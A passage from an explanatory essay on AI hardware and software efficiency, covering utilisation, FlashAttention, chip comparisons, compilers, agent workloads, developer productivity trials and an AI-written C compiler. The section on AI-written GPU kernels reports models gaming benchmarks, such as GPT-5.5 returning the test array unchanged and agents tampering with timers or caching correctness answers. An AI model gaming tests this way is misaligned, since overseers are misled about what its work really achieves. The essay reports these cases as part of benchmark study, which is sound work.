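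Chips can also run short of memory, because training has to keep intermediate results until it calculates the corrections. Discarding and recomputing these results reduced peak memory use by a quarter in another of their tests, but slowed training by 21%. They also considered moving the results to the ordinary processor's memory, but that would have required 384 GB per second over a link that carries 63 GB per second, and no scheduling can remove that limit.

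Finally, chips fail, and because they work in lockstep, one failure usually stops them all. The software saves the model at intervals, so after a failure it can restart from the last saved copy and lose only the work done since. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 chips in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. It still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

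### Model FLOP utilisation

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) puts a number on the combined effect of these losses. It is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic rate that goes into the calculations the model requires:

MFU = (tokens per second × operations required per token) / peak operations per second

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two of them, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the corrections to the parameters takes about four. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, uses this count and adds a term for attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another.

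A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 4.2 × 10¹¹ operations per training token. Suppose 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, process 950,000 tokens per second. They do about 4 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second out of a possible 10¹⁸, for an MFU of 40%. Training on 15 trillion tokens would take 183 days at this rate and 73 days at 100% MFU. So better software could make the run at most 2.5 times as fast on the same chips with the same arithmetic.

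Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM language model popularised the measure, according to *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026). The table compares each run's speed with the 16-bit peak of its chips. The Megatron Core percentages are the speeds in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) divided by those peaks.

| Training run | Chip | MFU |
|---|---|---|
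| GPT-3, 2020 | Nvidia V100 | 21% |
| PaLM, 2022 | Google TPU v4 | 46% |
| Llama 3, largest model, 2024 | Nvidia H100 | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 in Megatron Core, 2026 | Nvidia H100 | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 in Megatron Core, 2026 | Nvidia GB200 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 in Megatron Core, 2026 | Nvidia GB300 | 49% |
| Tao and colleagues, 1.2 trillion parameters, 2026 | Nvidia B300 | 38% |

The GB300's peak is about 2,500 trillion operations per second, 20 times the V100's 125 trillion. Useful work per chip rose even more, about 46-fold, between the first run in the table and the GB300 run. If software had stood still, MFU should have fallen steeply.

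Some of that rise comes from arithmetic with shorter numbers. Tao and colleagues did much of the 1.2-trillion-parameter run in 8-bit arithmetic. The chip's 8-bit peak is about twice its 16-bit peak, and measured against the 8-bit peak, the run's MFU would be about 19%. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) points out that with 4-bit training, MFU measured against the 16-bit peak can exceed 100%.

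MFU also excludes work that the software repeats by design. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, one run's measured utilization rose from 26% to 33% when its team counted recomputation.

Benchmark runs also somewhat overstate the speed of real training. Megatron Core's tests spread tokens evenly among the experts, and Tao and colleagues assigned them at random. When two of Tao and colleagues' smaller models assigned the tokens instead, training was about 1% slower for one and 9% slower for the other. A real run can even fail if too many tokens go to the same few experts. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection reports that this sometimes made chips run out of memory while it was training Beam.

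### The memory limit on generating text

When a chip generates text for one user, its memory bandwidth limits its speed, so faster arithmetic alone wouldn't help. The chip has to read every parameter to produce a token, and it can't start the next token until it has finished the current one. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up 70 GB, so memory that delivers 8 TB per second can support at most about 114 tokens per second. Generating them takes about 16 trillion operations per second, less than 1% of the B200's 16-bit peak.

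A monitoring tool may show a chip as busy even while its MFU falls, because waiting for memory still counts as activity (*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, 2026).

Software can't speed up the memory, but it can handle many users together, so that one read of the parameters produces a token for each of them. In this example, arithmetic would become the limit at about 140 users, ignoring the stored record of each conversation, which the chip also has to read.

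Developers can also store parameters in fewer bits. Reflection converted most of Beam's parameters from 16 bits to 4, which cut the model's size from 934 GiB to about 274 GiB. On the same eight B300 chips, with eight requests at a time, each user received 199 tokens per second instead of 126. When the chips served as many users as they could at 50 tokens per second each, total output was 4.2 times that of the 16-bit version. The average score on 22 benchmarks fell by 0.45 percentage points.

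A third method, speculative decoding, uses the idle arithmetic units. A small model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes little longer than producing one token. With the right rule for rejecting predictions, the output has the same probability distribution as the large model's own. Reflection reports that speculative decoding made Beam 1.9 to 3 times as fast.

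### FlashAttention

Attention shows how long software can take to catch up with a new chip. For each token, the model scores its relevance to every other token, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. A text of 8,192 tokens has 67 million scores, or 134 MB in 16-bit numbers, and a model repeats the calculation many times in every layer. The fast memory inside each of a chip's processors holds only a few hundred kilobytes. Early programs therefore wrote all the scores to main memory, read them back to compute the weights, wrote the weights to main memory, and read those back to take the average.

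FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, uses tiling, as Leiserson's matrix program did. It loads a block of tokens into fast memory, computes their scores and uses them immediately, so it never stores the full set. This is difficult because each weight equals e^score divided by the sum of e^score over its row, and so depends on every score in the row. Programs also first subtract the row's largest score from each score to keep the exponentials from becoming too large.

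FlashAttention handles this with running totals. For each row, it keeps the largest score so far (m), the sum of e^(score − m), and the weighted sum of the values it is averaging. When a block contains a larger score, m′, it multiplies both sums by e^(m − m′) before adding the new block's terms. Suppose the first block contains only the score 1 and the second only the score 3. After the first block, m is 1 and the sum is 1. The second block changes m to 3, so the old sum shrinks to e^(−2), or 0.135, and the new score adds 1. The weights are 0.135/1.135 and 1/1.135, or 12% and 88%, the same as a single calculation would give. The first version was two to three times as fast as PyTorch's standard attention, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026).

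Each later version uses the chip more fully. The utilisation figures are the highest the developers reported for 16-bit arithmetic, or the range if they gave one.

| Version | Paper | Chip and year of announcement | Main change | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2022 | A100, 2020 | Tiling | 25–40% |
| 2 | 2023 | A100, 2020 | Divides long texts among more of the chip's processors | 50–73% |
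| 3 | 2024 | H100, 2022 | Computes weights for one block while multiplying another | 75% |
| 4 | 2026 | B200, 2024 | Relieves the units that compute exponentials | 71% |

Version 2 reached only about 35% of the H100's peak speed, so owners of the new chip waited about two years for public software that used most of that speed. Version 3 doesn't run on the B200 at all, because Nvidia replaced the instructions it relied on. Sutter's "free lunch", in which old programs sped up on each new processor, doesn't apply here.

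Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, explain why the B200 needed a new design as well as new instructions. Its matrix units work twice as fast per clock cycle as the H100's, but its units for exponentials are no faster. For a block of 256 by 128 scores, the matrix multiplications and the exponentials each take 2,048 cycles. On the H100, the multiplications would take 4,096 cycles, leaving plenty of time to compute the exponentials alongside them.

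Version 4 therefore computes 10–25% of the exponentials with a polynomial approximation on the ordinary arithmetic units. It also skips the correction to the running totals when the maximum has risen only slightly, and makes up for this at the end. It was up to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN, Nvidia's own library. Nvidia had supported attention on the B200 early, so the two-year lag applies to public code. Nvidia later added many of the same techniques to cuDNN, which is now about as fast.

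The latest improvement is small. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) subtracts a fixed number in the softmax instead of the running maximum where this is safe, so those rows need no corrections. Its GPU kernels are 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average, though slower in some cases. In one test, the matrix units were working in about 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so removing all the idle time would increase speed by less than 4%.

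That 96% is a share of the chip's cycles, and it can be a smaller share of the advertised peak because chips lower their clock rate under heavy load to stay within their power limit. Some of the gap between MFU and 100% therefore comes from limits on power and cooling. Attention is also only part of a model. If attention takes 20% of the running time, making it 7.3% faster speeds up the whole model by 1.4%.

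The next chip, the B300, computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200, as *FLAMIA* (2026) notes, so replacing them helps less there. *FLAMIA* adapts FlashAttention-4's design to train with 4-bit and 8-bit attention. Even chips with the same architecture name can need different code. *MpFA* (2026) explains that GPU kernels for the Blackwell gaming card can't make full use of the data-centre Blackwell chips, which move data to their matrix units differently.

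### Nvidia and AMD chips with the same speed on paper

If two chips have nearly the same specifications, a difference in their performance is probably due largely to software. AMD's MI350X can perform up to 2,300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and Nvidia's B200 up to 2,250 trillion. Both have memory bandwidth of up to 8 TB per second. The AMD chip has 1.6 times as much memory, while the Nvidia chip has faster links to neighbouring chips.

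*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta moved training of its recommendation models, which choose posts and advertisements, from Nvidia's B200 to AMD's MI350X. Tools can translate Nvidia code for AMD chips automatically, and the result usually works. But Nvidia chips run threads in groups of 32 and AMD chips in groups of 64, so code that assumes 32 wastes part of the AMD chip. Further tuning made training up to 1.5 times as fast as the direct translation. On average, the AMD chips reached 101% of the B200's throughput.

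So a direct translation could leave a third of the attainable speed unused. But some of the gain came from changing the models rather than correcting poor software. Meta adapted them to use AMD's larger memory, which made training 20% faster. Meta also ran the MI350X at 1,000 watts and the B200 at 750, which favours AMD in the comparison. Several of the paper's authors work for AMD.

Comparisons of text generation are harder to interpret. *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* (Chen, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a six-month study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that performance varied by task. Two later results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 models contradict each other. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026) puts the AMD chip ahead when many people use the model at once and the B200 ahead otherwise. SemiAnalysis found that the B200 produced three times as many tokens per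 chip as the AMD chip at 38 tokens per second per user, and 47% more at 67. The slower setting suits many simultaneous users, the case in which Signal65 found the AMD chip faster. Signal65 ran the same serving program on both chips, and other programs or settings could explain much of the difference between the two results.

AI chips' rankings can change without any new hardware. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, AMD's MI355X matched one B200 set-up on performance per dollar until 21 August 2026, and the order changed within a week. AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* reports that software updates after February 2026 significantly reduced the MI355X's cost per token. AMD also made large gains in an industry benchmark, where the MI355X matched the B200 on one test. StorageReview found that these gains came mainly from switching to 4-bit numbers, the same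 change that quadrupled Beam's output.

### Compilers for AI chips

Nobody can hand-tune a GPU kernel for every combination of operations, so frameworks also use compilers. The most useful optimization these compilers make is fusion, which combines several operations into one kernel. Suppose a model scales a 1 GB array, adds a constant and replaces negative numbers with zero. Three separate kernels each read and write the whole array, moving 6 GB in total. A single fused kernel reads each number once, does all three steps and writes the result, moving 2 GB. At 8 TB per second, this cuts the time spent moving data from 0.75 milliseconds to 0.25.

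Google introduced XLA in 2017 for its TensorFlow framework, and a later framework, JAX, depends on it. JAX runs a Python function once with placeholders instead of real numbers and records the operations. XLA then fuses these operations and compiles them for arrays of the same sizes as the placeholders. The program reuses the compiled code until it receives an array of a different size, and then XLA has to compile again.

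PyTorch added torch.compile in 2023. It works much like the JIT compilers for Python and JavaScript, with guards that check whether its assumptions still hold. It reads a function's bytecode just before the function runs and extracts the array operations. If it can't handle part of the code, it leaves that part to ordinary Python and compiles the pieces on either side. In 2024 its developers reported that it made training 1.41 times as fast and running trained models 2.27 times as fast, on average across more than 180 models.

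On GPUs, torch.compile writes most of its code in Triton, a language that Philippe Tillet and colleagues introduced in 2019. A Triton programmer writes Python-like code for the operations on one tile of data, and the compiler determines how to divide the work among threads and when to move data. This is much easier than programming the chip directly, but the resulting code can be slower. On the B200, FlashAttention-4 computed attention 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton version.

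PyTorch had the same problem with FlexAttention, a tool that compiles whatever variant of attention a researcher describes. Its compiled code fell behind on Blackwell chips, so its developers rebuilt it on top of FlashAttention-4.

But a language can offer both convenience and speed. Stashuk and colleagues wrote their faster GPU kernels in an extension of Triton that gives the programmer control over memory and timing. FlashAttention-4 is written in a language embedded in Python. Compiling one of its GPU kernels takes 2.5 seconds, compared with 55 for FlashAttention-3, so programmers can try many more ideas in a day.

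### The hardware lottery

In a 2019 paper, *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google argued that software may determine which designs researchers pursue, because it determines how fast those designs run. Their example was capsule networks, an image-recognition design that uses small matrices where ordinary networks use single numbers. The central operation resembled a standard one, but nobody had written a fast GPU kernel for it. Programs that built it from existing operations spent much of their time rearranging data. Barham and Isard thought that researchers would avoid such designs because experiments would take too long, and that nobody would then have a reason to improve the tools.

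Sara Hooker, also at Google, named the wider problem in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example was neural networks, which became practical only when researchers ran them on gaming graphics chips, as with AlexNet.

Recent practice partly supports them. FlashAttention made exact attention about as fast as many of the approximations proposed to replace it, so the established design gained from years of tuning that its rivals didn't get. Researchers also adapt new designs to the chips. Mamba, a 2023 alternative to attention, came with its own GPU kernel, and the next year its developers redesigned Mamba to do more of its work as matrix multiplication.

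Recommendation models can use very little of a chip's speed, partly because they spend much of their time looking things up in tables. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) measured an MFU of 1.43% for one such model and therefore searched for designs with a high MFU rather than few operations.

Mixture-of-experts models are the best counterexample. The design suited existing tools poorly, but most leading open-weight models now use it. In early tests by Tao and colleagues, adding experts slowed training even though the work per token hardly changed, because software built for ordinary models kept gathering every expert's parameters from other chips. After they rewrote much of that software, a model with 137 billion parameters trained about as fast per chip as one with 70 billion that did the same work per token.

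A poor fit can therefore delay a good idea rather than end it, if someone will pay for new software. Large companies backed mixture-of-experts models, while capsule networks never had support on that scale and may also have been a worse idea. Nobody can count the good designs that researchers dropped after a slow first experiment, so the size of the lottery's effect is unknown.

### GPU kernels written by AI

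AI could weaken the lottery by making GPU kernels easy to write. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. It found a better way to divide matrices into tiles for an important GPU kernel used to train Google's Gemini models. The kernel became 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have accounted for only about 5% of the original training time.

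Stanford researchers had meanwhile built KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks in which a model must replace PyTorch operations with faster GPU kernels. In *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn't Mean to Publish (Yet)*, Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang (2025) reported AI-written code that ran one common operation almost five times as fast as PyTorch and matched PyTorch on matrix multiplication. But they compared it with PyTorch's default 32-bit arithmetic, and a single line of code lets PyTorch use the chip's much faster matrix units with slightly less precision.

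In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) switched that setting on and repeated the benchmark with seven models. They also added hidden tests, because some models had exploited the original ones. One task was to replace negative numbers with zero, but the test data contained no negative numbers. GPT-5.5 wrote code that recognised the size of the test array and returned it unchanged, for an apparent speedup of 374 times. With both corrections, GPT-5.5 was still the best of the seven, but its average speedup fell from 1.43 times to 0.88, so its code was slower on average than PyTorch.

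False speedups are common. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another benchmark, rejected 14.5% of the submissions from an AI agent. The most common trick was calculating at lower precision than the task allowed. Others were replacing the timing function, running work where the timer couldn't detect it, and saving answers from the correctness check to return during the timed run. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes apparent speedups of more than 1,000 times that arose because a test reused its inputs. The agents' instructions had to include rules against such tricks, and people still designed the tests and stepped in when progress stalled.

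*KernelBench-Verified* understates what AI can do, since each model had five attempts at a task and couldn't run its code and revise it. Agents that can run and revise their code now compete with the best human work. *Ask, Don't Equip* (November 2026) compared GPU attention kernels written by coding agents with FlashAttention-3, FlashAttention-4 and cuDNN. On one set of short tasks for Blackwell chips, the agents' kernels were twice as fast as FlashAttention-4. Most of that speedup came from avoiding FlashAttention-4's launch overhead in Python, and on the chip itself the two were about equally fast. The user still gets the answer sooner, but an agent can remove this overhead only once, and the speedup shrinks as tasks get longer.

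AI may help most where people have done less tuning. Zhang, Rahman and colleagues used agents to move Nvidia code to AMD chips. The agents compiled the code, used the error messages to fix it until it worked, and wrote substitutes for libraries that AMD lacked. Automated tuning then made various GPU kernels 1.6 to 2 times as fast. In November 2026 the cloud company Together AI launched a service in which agents rewrite GPU kernels. Cross (2026), in *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI*, reports that in the company's own tests the service produced up to 3.7 times as many tokens per chip on AMD's MI355X. An engineer must approve each change before it is used for customers' requests.

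## 2025–2026: AI agents that use ordinary software and write it

An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by running programs and reading their output. A faster chip or a better GPU kernel speeds up the model, but the agent also spends time waiting for those programs. An agent that fixes bugs, for example, uses compilers, test programs and an operating system that people wrote for human users. Agents also write software, so they might be able to speed up the programs they wait for.

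### One task, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent's control program starts a sandbox, usually a container with a copy of the project and the tools it needs, so that a mistake can't damage anything else. The model reads the request and writes a command, such as a search of the project's files for a function's name. The control program passes the command to the operating system, which starts a process to run it. The control program then adds the output to the text the model reads next. The model edits a file, compiles the project, runs the tests, reads the errors and usually repeats these steps several times.

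Only the model's turns use the AI chip. Starting the sandbox, searching, saving the edit, compiling and testing all use ordinary processors, memory and disks.

Most of the tools that agents use are old. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, recorded agents working on 144 programming tasks. Commands in Bash, a descendant of the Unix shell, took 81% of the agents' tool time with one model and 99% with another. Bash still starts most commands with fork, as the first Unix shells did. It suits language models because the commands and their results are text.

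### How the time divides

In those 144 tasks, the model's reasoning took 40–45% of the time, starting the container and the agent took 31–48%, and tools took 13–24%. The average task lasted 5.8 minutes with Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran in the cloud, and 10.8 minutes with GLM-4.7-Flash, which ran on a local chip. Reading or editing a file took less than half a second, while a Bash command took 4 to 6 seconds on average.

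Start-up took an unusually high share of the time. The container program spent most of the start-up adjusting the ownership of files in images that averaged 3.5 GB, and a different set-up could avoid much of that work. The tasks were also short, and a four-minute start-up would take less than 1% of an eight-hour task.

Tools take a larger share of an agent's running time when the model runs on a faster chip. In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) timed a coding agent on two computers. With an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000, running code took 38% of the time on one set of programming problems and 25% on another. With the faster H200, it took up to 65%. For an agent that answered questions by searching a large collection of documents, the search took more than 80% of the time on either machine. The models had at most 32 billion parameters,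 and a bigger model would have taken longer to produce its output. Some of the researchers work for Intel, which sells the ordinary processors that run the tools.

In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, over the internet. Local tools took 39% of the time in coding tasks but only 10.5% in web searches. In the searches, the agent spent about half its time waiting for other companies' web services, which a faster local processor can't speed up.

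Choi and colleagues also tested how much a faster model helps. They replayed recorded model responses at the original speed and at a third of that speed, while a new bug-fixing request arrived every two seconds. When the tools had eight processor cores, agents finished tasks 2.59 times as quickly with the faster responses as with the slower ones. With two cores, they finished only 1.5 times as quickly, because faster responses led more agents to run tools at the same time, and the tools had to share the cores. By Amdahl's law, these speedups are equivalent to making 92% of the task three times as fast with eight cores, and 50% with two.

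In a ten-minute task, the model might need four minutes, start-up four and the tools two, which is close to the split that Zheng and colleagues measured. Making the model ten times as fast would cut the task to 6.4 minutes, making the agent 1.56 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast model would make the agent only 1.67 times as fast, because start-up and the tools would still take six minutes. Larger gains require changes to the ordinary software.

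| Change | Model (minutes) | Start-up | Tools | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 | |
| Model ten times as fast | 0.4 | 4 | 2 | 6.4 | 1.56 times |
| Start-up also ten times as fast | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.6 times |
| Tools also twice as fast | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.8 | 5.6 times |

### Reducing the wait

Running many agents at once finishes more tasks per hour, though each task takes at least as long as before. Agents leave the processor idle most of the time, and in measurements by Zheng and colleagues they used less than 14% of one core on average. Memory ran out first, because an agent could briefly need 2 to 4 GB while running tests. If each agent reserved enough memory for its peak, a machine with 128 GB had room for only 32 to 64.

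Choi and colleagues found other limits when they raised the rate of requests from 0.5 to 6 per second. Bug-fixing tasks took 2.4 times as long because all the processor cores were busy. Another set of coding tasks took 6.4 times as long, mainly because the disk couldn't write any faster. A third set, made up of small programs, didn't slow down.

Operators can also prepare the environment in advance. They can keep a sandbox running between commands, which wastes memory and processor time, or save a snapshot and restore it when the model next needs it, which takes time on each occasion. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) found that sandboxes in its test system, *Aries*, left their processors idle more than 80% of the time. An ideal system would cost a third as much as one that keeps every sandbox running.

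Faster tools would help most with testing, which took 73% of Bash time with Haiku and 45% with GLM. In at least 85% of the tasks, the agent ran the same test command three or more times in a row, and one did so 56 times. Running only the tests that a change could affect would save much of this work. Make, a Unix program from 1976, applies the same idea to compiling by recompiling only the files that depend on something that has changed.

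Tools designed for agents can look different from tools for people. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a test program designed for agents. It printed only a few lines, because the model can read only a limited amount of text at once. It put the word ERROR and the reason on the same line, so that an agent could find both with one search. Carlini also found that Claude did not keep track of time and would spend hours running tests, so he added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of them.

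Some control programs start a new process for every command, and each time the operating system takes time to load the program and set up its memory. *AgentLens* (2026) found that others do more of the work inside a process that is already running, which avoids this delay.

No single limit on how many tools run at once suits every agent. When Choi and colleagues set the limit to the number of cores, document searches became 3.2 times as fast, but bug-fixing tasks took 2.8 times as long because commands had to queue.

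Operating systems can adapt too. Zheng and colleagues used eBPF, which loads small programs into a running Linux kernel, to control memory separately for each command an agent runs. In a preliminary test, this reduced the delay for the slowest 5% of high-priority operations by 29%. Most of these remedies use techniques that programmers already had. Ordinary software limits agents today, but much of that limit exists because nobody has yet tuned the software for them.

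### Do programmers work faster with AI?

The best early evidence on AI and programming productivity comes from a randomised trial by METR, the group that estimates AI models' time horizons. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, according to METR (2026). The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

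METR compared the same people doing similar work in the same period, which avoids a problem with older productivity data. The study also shows that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds up their work or slows it down. But the developers knew their projects thoroughly, which left less for AI to add, and the tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to help. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original developers (about 1.22 times as fast) and 4% less for the new ones (about 1.04 times as fast), but both confidence intervals included no effect. The original group's interval ran from 38% less time to 9% more.

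METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. Time was also hard to measure because some developers did other work while an agent ran.

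An outside analysis of the same data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated speedups of 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and developers. Its overall estimate was 20%, under assumptions chosen to favour AI.

People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. Value is closer to productivity than speed is, because a person can work faster on tasks that matter less. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates. Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was finding a slowdown. They may have had easier work or better habits than the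 developers in the trial, or may have overestimated the benefit, as those developers did.

*The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) cites a report by CircleCI, which runs automated tests for software teams. The number of code changes nearly doubled in a year for the top 5% of teams and stayed flat for the bottom half. These figures don't show how much AI contributed to the increase, and AI can produce more changes, like more lines of code, without getting more done.

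These trials also tested older agents, and nobody has published a comparable randomised result for the far more capable agents of late 2026. Such trials become harder to run as agents improve, because fewer programmers will agree to work without them.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

A program that passes its tests can still be hard to maintain. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, built the FrontierCode benchmark to test for this. According to *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also listed what they would check before merging a change (accepting it into the project).

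The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) classes some of these criteria as "blockers". A maintainer would refuse a change that gives wrong results, runs too slowly or alters parts of the program it didn't need to. Other criteria, such as readability and style, count towards quality but wouldn't necessarily stop a merge.

TechStackups reports that the best model in June 2026 scored 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks. On the 50 hardest, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4%, according to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026). Even the best models that month therefore fell well short of what maintainers want.

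This matters for productivity because somebody has to review the changes that aren't good enough. Suppose an agent writes a change instantly, a person needs 30 minutes to review it, and half the changes are unusable and take two hours to redo by hand. Each change then takes the person 1.5 hours on average, compared with two hours without the agent, so the person works only 1.33 times as fast. If nine in ten changes were usable, the average would be 42 minutes and the person would work 2.9 times as fast.

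### A C compiler for $20,000

Writing a compiler is a demanding test for an AI because a compiler must handle any valid program, and a small mistake in it can corrupt every program it compiles. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler in the language Rust. They worked in parallel for two weeks without internet access, and using the model cost just under $20,000. The compiler had 100,000 lines of code and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It compiled a version of Linux that starts up and runs on three kinds of processor, as well as the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis and the video game Doom.

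OS/360's programmers wrote 2,000 to 3,000 lines per man-year on compilers. At that rate, 100,000 lines would take 33 to 50 man-years. The comparison overstates the agents' productivity, because lines of code are a poor measure of work and these agents tended to write the same function more than once. The agents also had resources that IBM's programmers lacked, including thorough test suites and a finished compiler to check against.

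The finished compiler was GCC, the free compiler that most people use to build Linux. At first the agents could not compile Linux, because all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's work. Carlini then wrote a program that compiled most of Linux's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and the agents could narrow it down further. This let each agent look for a different bug.

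The compiler still had gaps. On Intel-type processors, Linux starts with 16-bit code that must fit in 32 KB, but Claude's compiler produced more than 60 KB, so GCC had to compile that part. Claude's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were also unreliable. By the end, new features and fixes often broke something that had worked.

The compiler produced slow programs. Carlini found that even with every optimisation switched on, its code was less efficient than GCC's with optimisation switched off. *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical Chips and Cheese article with real measurements, reports results for eight SPEC benchmark programs on three recent processors. On average, the programs ran at less than 30% of the speed of versions compiled by GCC. Some executed more than ten times as many instructions, and one crashed every time on the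 Arm chip.

That loss is about as large as the entire gain from optimisation that Scott measured in 2001 for programs working mostly with integers. In the worst case, a Perl benchmark compiled with Claude's compiler scored 0.76 on a fast Intel chip from 2024, where 1 is the speed of a Sun server from the 2000s. The slower code cancelled out nearly two decades of hardware progress.

Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, thought the project was a milestone but saw nothing new in its design, writing that "implementing known abstractions is not the same as inventing new ones". To him, it resembled a good textbook compiler, and some parts seemed written to pass the tests rather than to handle C in general.

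This supports the view that AI-written systems software repeats old ideas, but only for that model and that task. Carlini had asked for a compiler compatible with GCC, which left little room for a new design. The AI systems that found faster algorithms for matrix multiplication and 3-SAT eight months later did produce new ideas, but on problems where a proof could establish whether an idea was right. No proof can establish whether a new way of organising an operating system is good, and judging it may take years of use.

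### Proofs for 123 libraries

A proof offers more certainty than tests, since tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. But proving anything about real software used to take a lot of work. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, required about 20 person-years.

Kleppmann (December 2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would make such proofs easy to produce and more necessary, because people can't review all the code that AI writes. Language models suit this work even though they make mistakes, because a proof checker, a small program that verifies every step, rejects any faulty proof and the model tries again.

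Less than a year later, Anthropic and the company Theorem did this on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library random data to see whether it crashes. It turned each test into the claim that no input of up to 64 MB can crash the program, then proved that claim. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs covered 239 tests.

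The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. No person would write or read that much, but nobody has to, because the proofs are checked by software. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

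A library that is guaranteed never to crash can still give wrong answers. The proofs also don't cover hardware faults or programs that run several threads at once. They apply to code compiled for RISC-V processors, but most servers and phones use processors with different instructions.

Claude proved stronger statements about two other programs. It proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the published standard. This code is a small part of an operating system, but millions of machines run it. Claude also proved that a new interpreter for a subset of Python, written in Rust, follows a formal description of the language. To check that description, the team ran 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and CPython. The results differed for 0.05% of the programs, all in known special cases.

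This kind of work could make old software last longer. Memory errors are one of the main reasons to replace C code with Rust. If an AI can prove that a C library has no memory errors, its owners have less reason to rewrite it. Claude worked on the compiled programs directly, so nobody had to translate them into another language first.

### Leaner software, or more of it?

Cheap programming labour could lead to faster software. Wirth blamed bloat mainly on time pressure, which kept programmers from making the several attempts that a simple design needs, and an agent can make those attempts overnight. Cheaper labour also makes tuning pay off sooner. For a program that runs an hour a day on one core, $2,000 of a programmer's tuning takes over a century to recoup, but if an agent did the same work for $20, it would take a little over a year.

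But when code is easier to write, people write more of it. Lattner expects them to write programs that weren't worth the effort before, as they did when compilers replaced assembly language, and he asks who will maintain them all. Carlini found that language models also add redundant code, often reimplementing functions the project already had, and he assigned one agent just to merge the duplicates. Nobody will ask for most new programs to be fast, and an agent that only has to pass tests has no reason to optimize them for speed.

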